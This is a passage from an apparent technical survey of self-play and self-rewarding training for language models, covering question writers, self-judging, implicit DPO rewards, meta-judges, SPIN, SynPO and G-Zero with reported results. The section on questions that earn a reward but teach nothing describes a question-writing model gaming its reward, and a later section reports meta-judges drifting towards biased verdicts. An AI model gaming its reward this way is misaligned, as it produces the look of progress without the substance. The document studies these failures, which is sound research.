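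To keep the training from producing nonsense, a KL penalty holds the questions close to what the original model would write, and a frozen copy of that model gives each question and answer up to seven points for clarity and helpfulness. These points count towards the rewards of both the questioner and the answerer. Without them, some runs degenerated, and with one reward model the answerer began to reply to most requests in Python code. The reward does not directly discourage repetition.

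The questions became harder during training. After 500 updates, one was about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to project-based learning. After 1,000, another was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only 12 litres of air. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original. The same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing dataset won 40.9%. Ties count separately here, so a model compared with itself would win about a third of the time. Both gains are therefore modest, but training on the self-written questions worked almost as well as training on the dataset.

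The table sets out how these methods differ.

| Method | What guides the question writer | What limits repetition | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, by Wang and colleagues | Example tasks | Filters for wording | Its own answers, without comparisons |
| eva, by Ye and colleagues | Questions with a large score gap | Varied rewriting instructions | Preference pairs, scored by an outside reward model |
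| Self-questioning, by Chen and colleagues | A reward when some answers agree but not all | Writing problems one at a time | Majority votes, or tests for code |
| R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues | A reward that peaks when half the answers agree | A penalty for similar wording | Majority votes |
| Language Self-Play, by Kuba and colleagues | A reward for low-scoring answers, plus quality points | No direct measure | Reward-model scores, plus quality points |

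### Questions that earn a reward but teach nothing

A question writer can often earn its reward without helping the answerer. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a case in which the chance of success stays at the ideal level whatever the answerer does. For example, if the question asks for the result of a coin toss, the answerer will be right half the time and never improve, but the question writer will keep earning the full reward.

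The failure seen in practice is less extreme. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that self-written problems get worse when the question writer's reward depends only on the answerer's performance. This decline became visible only because the paper's runs were longer than earlier ones.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's reward unchanged, favoring an even split and penalizing repetition. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the answerer disagree, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the other two roles.

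Other methods base the questions on material from outside the model. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) starts with real programming problems that the model could not solve after ordinary training. For each problem, the question writer produces an easier variant, then a harder version of that variant, so that the model can work up to the original in steps. This improved the success rate within 20 attempts by 2.5% over unguided self-play.

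In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to turn practical decisions, such as scheduling, into mathematical optimisation problems. Standard optimisation software checks that each new problem has a solution. The question writer then gets a higher reward if the problem's variables and constraints depend on one another. Problems that the answerer currently finds moderately difficult set the target for this interdependence. Rewarding this structure worked better than rewarding a particular solve rate.

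### Should the questions be hard?

Most of these systems avoid easy questions, but Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* that easy questions were the most useful for preference pairs. They took about 61,000 questions from UltraFeedback, had the policy answer each ten times, and measured difficulty by the average score from an outside reward model, with a lower average meaning a harder question. GPT-4o's own ratings put questions in the same quarter of the difficulty range more than 85% of the time. They then trained separate models with DPO on different subsets, pairing the best and worst of five answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

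| Training questions | Tulu 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.1% | 17.6% | 23.8% |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| Equal number from the other three quarters | 29.5% | 28.6% | 34.8% |
| All questions | 34.4% | 29.2% | Not reported |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 31.4% | Not reported |

Hard questions helped, but less than the others. Results improved steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest. Xiao and colleagues tried to make better use of the hard ones with Tulu. Training from easy to hard didn't help, and neither did picking the chosen answer from 20 samples instead of five. When the much larger Llama 3 70B wrote the chosen answers, the win rate was 34.4% in one setting and 26.1% in another, so poor chosen answers don't seem to be the main problem. Dropping the hard questions was the only fix that worked. The benefit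 is probably somewhat overstated, because 30% was the share that did best on AlpacaEval itself. On Arena-Hard, the gain over using all the questions was only 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "hard". R-Zero looks for problems to which the answerer gives differing answers, and discards those where fewer than three answers in ten agree. The hardest quarter in this study contains questions that get poor answers on average. If all the answers to a question are poor, the gap between their scores is small, so eva would also rarely select it. In eva's own comparison, favouring questions with a low average score did slightly worse than favouring none.

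The easiest quarter did best, although R-Zero's reasoning suggests that very easy questions teach little. The type of task may explain this. Ten answers to an easy mathematics problem will all be correct and get the same score, but answers to an easy request for a thank-you note can still include a good one and a much better one. Xiao and colleagues don't report score gaps for each quarter, so we can't tell from their results whether this explanation is right.

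In the UltraFeedback questions, Ye and colleagues found that the category with the lowest average score also had the largest gap between best and worst answers. Their method, eva, would favour that category, while a rule that keeps only the easiest questions would cut much of it, which suggests that the two approaches really conflict. The choice of test may explain part of the conflict. With offline DPO, eva's gains appeared on Arena-Hard and hardly at all on AlpacaEval, while dropping hard questions helped both models more on AlpacaEval. But the choice of test can't explain all of it, because with online DPO and more rewritten questions, eva also raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 55.2% to 59.1%.

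The findings conflict most directly with Language Self-Play, which rewards its question writer most for the kind of questions that did worst in this study. Ye and colleagues warn that such a reward often leads to unsolvable tasks, and the submarine example fits that description. Still, the study used existing questions and tested only three models. For the strongest, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, hard questions were almost as useful as the rest, so a rule like "keep the easiest 30%" would probably need to change as the policy improves.

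## How does the model judge its own answers?

Developers can get preference labels from a model's own judgement in two ways. They can ask the model to judge its answers, as Yuan and colleagues did with their five-point prompt, or they can calculate the labels from the probabilities it assigns to each answer. The second method needs no extra text and has often worked better on small models. Both methods produce many wrong labels, so several groups have tried to train the judge or reduce the influence of its doubtful labels.

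### Asking for a verdict

When the judge gives absolute scores, it rates one answer at a time and has to rate each answer more than once because its scores vary. Yuan and colleagues use 12 written judgements for each question, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses 77. In that paper's early experiments, collecting more than eleven judgements per answer did not improve the judge's agreement with people.

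In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two answers, so it doesn't need a consistent standard for what earns a score of 4. The drawback is that this takes many comparisons. Seven answers form 21 pairs, and comparing each pair in both orders takes 42 judgements.

Comparisons seem especially useful in mathematics. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored whole solutions and also compared pairs of single steps. Its comparisons agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, but its scores agreed only 32% of the time. Some of this difference may arise because a single step is much easier to check than a whole solution.

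A judge can choose between two answers without writing an explanation. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show the judge a question with answers labelled A and B, then read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. If "A" gets 60% of the probability and "B" 40%, the preference strength is 0.6. Lee and colleagues had already used much the same method to get labels from a separate model.

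Ordinary DPO would discard this number, but Zhai and colleagues keep it as the target $p$ of a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,p \log \hat p + (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)\,\big], \qquad \hat p = \sigma(m)$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin, so $\hat p$ is the preference strength that the policy's own probabilities imply. The update to the policy is proportional to $p - \hat p$. With a target of $p = 0.6$, the update reaches zero when the margin is about 0.41. DPO in effect sets $p$ to 1 for every pair, so its update never reaches zero. It therefore keeps widening the margin between two answers even when they are nearly tied. In Zhai and colleagues' tests on TinyLlama, a small model, the soft loss worked well with self-judged pairs and the DPO loss worked poorly.

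To reduce the number of comparisons, the judge first compares each answer with a blank one, which gives a rough ranking. It then compares the best answer with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. For 21 answers, this takes 21 comparisons with the blank and 10 between answers, instead of the 210 needed to compare every pair.

The judge in this method is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, so it can't improve as the policy does. Its accuracy depends on the starting model. Without training, TinyLlama picked the answer that people preferred 45% of the time in helpful dialogue and 52% in summarisation, no better than guessing, while Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 67% in summarisation. Zhai and colleagues then trained Mistral on 200 questions with 21 answers each, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the starting model 95% of the time. That figure probably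 overstates the improvement, since they note that GPT-4 favours long answers and that the trained models write longer ones.

### Reading the label from the model's probabilities

DPO leaves a scoring rule behind in any model it trains. Rafailov and colleagues used their formula for an answer's score to train a policy from labels. After training, the same formula, without the term that cancels, can produce labels:

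$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{initial}}(y \mid x)}$$

A model can score an answer by how much more likely preference training has made it. This score, called the implicit reward, extends what the model learned from earlier pairs to answers that nobody has labelled. Two groups built self-training methods on it in 2024. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with a small set of labelled pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DICE, which starts with a model that has already been through DPO.

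Take two answers to one question, with invented log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the current model | −120 | −95 |
| Log-probability under the initial model | −130 | −98 |
| Gain since preference training began | 10 | 3 |
| Implicit reward | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The rewards differ by 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67. The formula therefore gives A about a 67% chance of being the better answer, so A becomes the chosen answer.

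Ranking by the current model alone would favor B instead, because that model gives B a much higher probability. But an answer's total is often low just because the answer uses unusual words or is long, since every extra token lowers the total. Subtracting the initial model's figure removes most of that effect. Kim and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters by running their second round with different labels, starting from a model with a length-controlled win rate of 10.6% on AlpacaEval. The rate rose to 15.1% with the initial model as the baseline, 13.7% with the previous round's model, and 12.8% with no baseline. Labels from the outside model PairRM gave 13.6%.

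Kim and colleagues' full method starts with 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset. DPO on these pairs gives the first model that can produce implicit rewards. In each of three rounds, the current model writes two answers to each new question, and the formula labels them. For the 10% of pairs whose labels look least certain, they treat each label as 90% likely to be right.

Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 9.0% after the first 2,000 pairs to 15.4% after the three rounds. The same model reached only 9.3% when it was prompted to judge its own answers, and 11.9% when PairRM labelled them. Zephyr, a version of Mistral trained on the whole dataset's labels, scored 11.8%. Most of the gain came from the implicit rewards, since the method reached 14.4% without softened labels. The ordinary win rate rose much further, from 7.7% to 21.1%, which suggests the answers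 also became a lot longer.

### DICE's corrections for length and forgetting

Chen and colleagues measured this length problem directly. When they took the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards out of 16, the chosen answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Their correction subtracts a penalty for each character:

$$\hat r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

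Suppose answer A in the example has 500 characters, answer B has 300, and $\alpha$ is 0.005. A's reward falls from 1.0 to −1.5 and B's from 0.3 to −1.2, so B becomes the chosen answer.

The penalty could easily be too weak or too strong. Chen and colleagues set it by searching for the value of $\alpha$ that gives chosen and rejected answers about the same average length. They can do this before training, because changing $\alpha$ only requires re-sorting the same answers. In their first round with Zephyr, the search reduced the average length difference from 1,031 characters to −21. The trained model had a length-controlled win rate of 18.9%, compared with 13.3% without a penalty. Doubling the penalty shortened the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

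The second correction deals with forgetting. A model that trains only on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes and lose some of what it learned from the original pairs. DICE therefore draws half of each round's pairs from the dataset used in the first DPO training. Chen and colleagues describe these pairs as human preferences, although UltraFeedback's labels actually come from GPT-4. In the first round, mixing them in hardly changed the length-controlled win rate (19.0% instead of 18.9%) but made the answers shorter. Over two rounds, an equal mix did better than any other proportion they tried. A second round on the old pairs alone lowered Zephyr's win rate from 13.4% to 4.6%.

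Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr from 12.7% to 20.7% and a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO from 18.2% to 27.6%. With a judging prompt instead of implicit rewards, the same models reached 14.1% and 21.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that whole-number scores are too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good.

The table compares how much computation each system uses to produce the labels for one question. A reading is one pass of the network over existing text, which takes much less time than generating the same amount of text token by token.

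| Kind of label | System | Answers | Judgements to write | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Yuan and colleagues | 4 | 12 | None |
| Absolute score | *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | 7 | 77 | None |
| Probability of "A" or "B" | Zhai and colleagues | 21 | None | 31 |
| Implicit reward | Kim and colleagues | 2 | None | 4 |
| Implicit reward | Chen and colleagues | 16 | None | 32 |

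Implicit rewards take little compute, but they require a model that has already gone through preference training. If that training was poor, the labels will be poor too, and Chen and colleagues warn that the process can then collapse.

### Training the judge on its own judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* argues that progress stalls because the standard method never trains the judge directly. It therefore adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model evaluates its own judgements. The same model also writes the answers and scores them.

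For each question, the method picks the answer whose eleven scores vary the most. The meta-judge receives the question, the answer, the five-point scale and two of the eleven judgements, and picks the judgement that applies the scale more accurately. It compares every pair of judgements in both orders, making up to 110 comparisons per question. A Bradley–Terry formula converts the results into a rating for each judgement. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains on these judgement pairs together with the answer pairs.

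The experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and four rounds of 5,000 questions. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4%. A comparison run with the same correction for length but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, the two runs scored 29.1% and 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

The meta-judge became more biased with training. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were the same, the rate at which it chose the judgement shown first rose from 48% to 88%. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers from 4.1 to above 4.7, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Only the first two rounds trained the judge, and the last two used only pairs of answers.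 The largest lead over the comparison run appeared in the fourth round, so it is unclear how much of that lead came from better judging.

### Using disagreement to find doubtful labels

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares successive versions of the model to try to detect less reliable labels. If the label for a pair is mostly noise, the current model and the previous round's model will often rank its two answers differently.

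CREAM samples five answers to each question and ranks them twice by implicit reward, once with each model. Five answers form ten pairs. If the two rankings put eight pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. CREAM rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a consistency of $(0.6+1)/2 = 0.8$. The average over all questions, $C$, then sets how firmly the model trains on its labels:

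$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The second term swaps the chosen and rejected answers. When $C$ is 0.8, training aims for an 80% preference for the chosen answer instead of complete certainty, much like Zhai and colleagues' soft loss. But CREAM uses the same $C$ for every pair in a round, so it makes the model more cautious in general without singling out the near-ties.

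Wang and colleagues ran two rounds on Llama 3 and Llama 2 models with about 7 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and school mathematics, and took many of the training questions from the same datasets. The oracle in the table is an outside reward model that also had access to the correct answers.

| Source of the labels | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
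| Before the rounds | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Implicit rewards | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Implicit rewards, with a hand-picked value of $C$ | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Oracle | 82.1% | 59.4% |

Ordinary self-rewarding seriously damaged Llama 2. Softening the labels prevented this, and a hand-picked softening value worked almost as well as the measured one. Neither improved much on the starting point, whereas better labels added ten percentage points. The weaker model mainly lacked an accurate judge, and softening the labels couldn't make up for that. On Llama 3, CREAM helped and finished ahead of the oracle, whose average fell in the second round.

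Zhou and colleagues compared a model's written judgments with its implicit reward after self-rewarding training. The two should favour the same answer, but in their experiments with Mistral 7B they disagreed on about 50% of pairs, the rate expected by chance. On new pairs, disagreement rose slightly over three rounds, from 49.5% to 52.5%.

Self-Consistent Internal Rewards trains a model's implicit reward and its judgments as a prompted judge to agree. For each pair of answers, the model calculates one preference probability from the implicit reward and another from the judge's "A" or "B" token, averaged over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. When either probability is above 70% for one answer, an extra loss pulls the other towards it. The loss also rewards confidence, since otherwise the two probabilities could agree by giving every answer 50%. DPO trains only on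 pairs where both probabilities favour the same answer, and the method recalculates these labels at every training step so that they never come from an outdated judge.

With 4,000 questions in each of three rounds, the method raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%. Starting from almost the same point, the model reached 10.7% with written scores alone, 14.2% with implicit rewards alone and 15.9% with labels from Skywork, an outside reward model. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 35.0% with the method and 24.0% with written scores. The extra loss and the selection of pairs can partly replace each other, since leaving out either one in the last round still raised Mistral 7B's win rate from 18.5% at the start of that round to more than 22%.

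### Judging one step at a time

A score for a whole mathematical solution doesn't show where the error is, and a solution can reach the correct result through a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the model judge each step as it writes.

The model proposes six versions of the next step and compares every two of them, making 15 comparisons. Each version gets a point for every comparison it wins. The version with the most points and the version with the fewest form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the higher-scoring one. If all six are tied, the model goes back and redoes the previous step. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the question and the earlier steps as context. An eight-step solution yields up to eight pairs but takes around 120 comparisons, which may be why the three rounds used only 400, 800 and 1,200 questions.

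Zhang and colleagues relied on a lot of outside help to prepare the judge. They first trained a separate model to rate steps in solutions and used it to find good and bad ones. They then had OpenAI's o1 write judgements with explanations, and kept those that matched the ratings. They trained the two models, Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B, to compare steps using about 4,200 of these judgements, and to write in steps using 28,889 worked solutions.

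Average accuracy over six mathematics tests changed as follows during the three rounds:

| Model and method | Before the rounds | After the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, judging whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, judging steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, judging whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, judging steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

These averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. Two of the six tests are competitions with 30 and 40 problems. With step judging, the 72B model solved eight more problems across these two, which accounts for about four-fifths of its average gain. On MATH, a much larger test, it rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. The 7B result is more convincing because that model also rose from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH.

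### Does the judge improve along with the answers?

All of these methods improved the answers, at least on some models. To find out whether the judge improves too, researchers must check it against an outside standard before and after the training rounds. The table lists the experiments that included this check.

| Experiment | Outside standard | Before the rounds | After the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
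| Yuan and colleagues, 70B | Human rankings | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, 8B | Human rankings | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| The same, without a meta-judge | Human rankings | 63.2% | 61.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Checked step judgements | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72B | Checked step judgements | 95.6% | 95.6% |

Only the oldest experiment shows a clear improvement in judging, and it is small. With a meta-judge, the model's agreement with people fell to 57.7% in the first round, rose to 66.6% in the second and then dropped again. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests this is because the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test. Results on model-written answers are also mixed. When each model picked the best and worst of seven such answers, GPT-4 agreed with the choice 64.5% of the time after four rounds with a meta-judge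 and 64.4% without one. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 had a firm preference, agreement was higher with the meta-judge (57.4% versus 53.0%), but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues see their judge's accuracy decline and then recover, and they link the recovery to the model's growing skill in mathematics. The changes are at most six answers out of 500, which is too few to support that reading. The big improvement came earlier, when training on the prepared judgements raised the 7B judge's accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%.

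CREAM is the clearest example of a judge that became more consistent without becoming reliable. After two rounds, the consistency between successive models was 0.92, compared with 0.46 for ordinary self-rewarding. Its rankings were also more accurate, but they matched the correct order in at most 70% of pairs.

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that the judge improves. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, and measured accuracy on the pairs where the written judge and the implicit reward agreed. This accuracy rose from round to round with their method and fell with ordinary self-rewarding. The judge and the reward also came to agree on more of the training pairs, so the rise probably doesn't come from a shrinking set of easy cases.

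Answers can apparently improve a lot even when the judge does not. Zhai and colleagues trained TinyLlama's judge on 2% of the dialogue data in one experiment and all of it in another. The first judge was right 57% of the time and the second 70%, but the policies trained with them scored almost the same, 0.955 and 0.958, compared with 0.919 for the starting model. A weak judge can be enough if its errors are random, because over thousands of pairs the wrong labels partly cancel out and the right ones add up.

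Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, and checking whether models agree doesn't reveal them. If last round's model and the current one both favour long answers, CREAM measures high consistency between them and gives the resulting labels more weight in training.

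## Can preference pairs be made without asking the model to judge?

A system can also label a preference pair by how it produced the two answers. If a model answers a question once unaided and once with help, the helped answer should usually be better, so the system marks it as chosen without comparing the two. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that a self-generated answer isn't useful for training until something determines whether it is good. In this method, the developers determine that in advance with one rule for every question.

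Such a rule has no built-in bias towards long answers or towards the answer shown first, although helped answers may still be longer on average. But it ignores what the answers say. If the help makes an answer worse, the pair goes into training with the wrong label, and there is no score to reveal the mistake. So we need an outside judge to check how often the chosen answer really is better in each of these systems.

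### Preferring a dataset's answers to the model's own

The simplest case is SPIN, the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts with a model already trained by supervised fine-tuning on a set of questions and answers. The model answers the same questions, and each pair uses the dataset's answer as the chosen response and the model's answer as the rejected one. SPIN doesn't generate new questions. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, with the model from the start of the round as the reference model.

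One of the questions is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer is that buses have historically been the most popular, with the caveat that this is not based on current data. The model answered with precise percentages, including 55% for cars, which it had probably made up. After one round of training, it answered the same question without percentages.

The paper works out what an ideal round of this training would do to the probability of each answer:

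$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_t$ is the model at the start of the round, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution the dataset's answers come from, and $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. Suppose the model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the dataset's writers would give it 4% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, the ratio of 4 becomes a factor of 2, so the probability rises to about 2%. In the next round the ratio is only 2, and the factor is about 1.4. The steps shrink as the model approaches the dataset, and they stop when the two match. At that point the preference label is random, because both answers come from the same distribution.

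Over four rounds, SPIN raised the average score of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32. Two more passes of supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset added less than one point, so the gain depends on using the model's own answers as rejected examples. After one round, SPIN did about as well as DPO training on 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled.

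The paper describes the answers in its dataset, UltraChat, as human-written, but OpenAI's models generated the dialogues. Labeling the dataset's answers as better therefore assumes that OpenAI's models answer better than a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which was reasonable for most questions but not all.

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, tested this assumption. They ran SPIN on the same kind of model and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with the dataset's. In every round, about 30% of the model's answers were as good or better. They count all of these as wrong labels, which overstates the problem because a tie does little harm, but some of the labels are clearly wrong. When asked for a review of a recently bought item of clothing, the model wrote a detailed review of a blouse, but SPIN would train it to prefer the dataset's answer, "I am incapable of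 purchasing clothes or reviewing them".

One remedy for mislabeled pairs is to have a stronger model score both answers before each round and swap the labels where necessary. This corrects many of the errors, but it requires a judge, which SPIN was designed to avoid.

### Preferring a revised answer to the original

SPIN can only use questions that already have a good answer. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit with a method called SynPO. It starts with 18,000 questions and good answers written by GPT-4 Turbo and uses them to train two helpers: a question writer and an improver.

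Dong and colleagues train their question-writing model to work from keywords. For each seed question, they take two keywords from the question and a third from an unrelated one. The model learns to reconstruct the question from the three words, which also teaches it to ignore a word that doesn't fit. To get a new question, they give it three words from a random paragraph of web text. A paragraph about beekeeping might supply "hive", "winter" and "sugar", and the model might write a question about how to feed bees through the cold months. The web text keeps the topics varied without a list of topics or any example questions in the prompt.

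Each round uses about 50,000 of these questions, which resemble one another less than the questions in UltraFeedback or Self-Instruct do. In a one-round test on Llama 3 with 20,000 questions of each kind, the length-controlled win rate was 24.3% with SynPO's questions, 23.8% with UltraFeedback's and 21.7% with Self-Instruct's. The keyword method's questions were therefore about as useful as those in UltraFeedback, an established dataset.

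At the start of each round, the current policy answers the seed questions. Dong and colleagues then train the improver, a fresh copy of the initial model, to rewrite each answer into GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same question. They leave out cases where a scoring model doesn't rate GPT-4 Turbo's answer clearly higher, since these would teach the improver to make answers worse.

The policy then answers the new questions, the improver rewrites its answers, and the rewritten versions become the chosen ones. The rejected answers come from the initial model, because every round restarts training from there. By the fourth round, the chosen answer has had the benefit of three rounds of training and a revision that the rejected answer lacks, so the label is more reliable than if it depended on the revision alone.

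For training, Dong and colleagues use SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ gives an average log-probability per token, so long answers aren't penalized for their length. The constant $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen answer's average must exceed the rejected answer's. With $\gamma = 1.6$, the value they use, and $\beta = 8$, the chosen answer needs a lead of 0.2 per token before the pair counts as better than undecided in the loss.

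The table compares SynPO with a self-rewarding baseline. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Mistral 7B, SynPO | Mistral 7B, self-rewarding | Llama 3 8B, SynPO | Llama 3 8B, self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Round 1 | 13.3% | 19.5% | 10.6% | 20.1% |
| Round 2 | 25.7% | 22.4% | 23.4% | 21.7% |
| Round 3 | 31.7% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 22.4% |
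| Round 4 | 34.0% | 26.1% | 32.1% | 24.8% |

The self-rewarding baseline was well ahead after one round, probably because it trains directly on the seed answers, while SynPO uses them only to prepare its helpers. SynPO led from the second round on. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same kind of questions, the same amount of training data and the same loss.

On Arena-Hard, SynPO's win rate fell slightly in the fourth round, from 24.1% to 22.8% for Mistral and from 32.5% to 31.4% for Llama 3. Drops of that size could be due to chance. SynPO's lead over self-rewarding was also less consistent on this benchmark, at 6.4 points for Llama 3 but only 1.7 for Mistral.

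Dong and colleagues don't report how often a revised answer is better, but they keep only the pairs in which a scoring model rates the revision clearly higher. They used the small PairRM for Mistral and a larger reward model, ArmoRM, for Llama 3. SynPO therefore still relies on a model to judge the answers, though not on the policy itself.

The quality of this filter seems to matter. Over the four rounds, Mistral's accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 34.7% to 31.1%, while Llama 3's rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues think ArmoRM was better at catching wrong answers. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two runs also trained different models. A revision can improve a solution's wording and layout but leave the wrong result in place, and a rule that always prefers the revision would reward that.

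They also admit that the improver sometimes just paraphrases. It learned from pairs of answers that two models had written independently, so few of the pairs show one answer correcting the other.

In *SGPO*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) train one model, the policy, to both write and revise answers. They give GPT-4 Turbo an answer from the policy and a good reference answer, and ask it to improve the policy's answer while staying close to the original wording and making it no better than the reference. They then fine-tune the policy on between 11,500 and 13,100 examples, made up of these corrections and GPT-4 Turbo's own answers to the same questions.

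Next, the policy answers about 61,000 questions from UltraFeedback, then revises each answer using the dataset's answer as a reference. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one, and the policy is trained on these pairs with a single pass of DPO. During the earlier fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues had hidden the reference answers so that the model wouldn't learn to copy them.

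GPT-4 Turbo preferred its own corrections to the original answers in 87% of comparisons on UltraFeedback questions, and to the reference answers in about half. Those corrections serve only to teach the policy how to revise. The pairs for DPO contain the policy's revisions, and the evidence that these are improvements is indirect. In 500 comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo judged the policy's revisions a better refinement of its answers than the reference answers about 70% of the time.

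The method raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 5.8% to 25.2% and that of Llama 3 8B from 7.3% to 20.6%. DPO on UltraFeedback's own labelled pairs raised them to 9.2% and 14.3%. With SPIN on the same questions, the win rates barely changed, ending at 5.5% and 7.5%.

A further comparison on Llama 3 helps explain the difference. Lee and colleagues started from the model that had learned to revise and changed only the chosen answers. The win rate was 15.0% with the dataset's answers and 20.6% with the model's own revisions. A model seems to learn more easily from a modest improvement on its own writing than from a finished answer in someone else's style. The rest of the lead over SPIN, from 7.5% to 15.0%, appeared without any revised answers in the pairs. Much of it probably comes from the fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's text.

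### Preferring an answer written with a hint

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same model and needs no good answers from outside. One copy writes a question and a short hint on how to answer it. The other copy answers once with the hint and once without, and the hinted answer becomes the chosen one. DPO then trains this second copy to write that kind of answer when it sees only the question.

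In one of the examples in the question writer's prompt, the question is a request for a resignation email that keeps future work together possible. The hint is to thank the manager for specific experiences, briefly give the reason for leaving, and offer to help with the transition. The hint should guide the approach without revealing the answer.

The question writer learns by GRPO from a signal called Hint-δ, which measures how much the hint changes the answerer's view of its own unaided answer:

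$$\delta(q,h,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h$ is the hint, $a$ is the answer written without the hint, with tokens $a_1$ to $a_T$, and the policy $\pi$ is the answerer. Suppose the tokens of $a$ have an average log-probability of −0.80 given only the question, and −0.95 given the hint as well. Then δ is 0.15, and the hint has made $a$ less likely. Averaging over the tokens stops the question writer from raising δ by asking for long answers.

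Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only when the question is difficult and the hint contains something the answerer lacked. If the question is easy, the model would have done what the hint says anyway, and an empty hint changes nothing. But δ measures how much difference the hint makes, and a hint can make a large difference without improving the answer. The hint "answer in French", for example, would make an English answer extremely unlikely, so δ would be very high even for a trivial question.

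The question writer's full reward subtracts two penalties:

$$r(q,h) = \delta(q,h,a) - 0.03\,\max\!\left(0, \frac{|h|-200}{100}\right) - \frac{|C|}{|B|}$$

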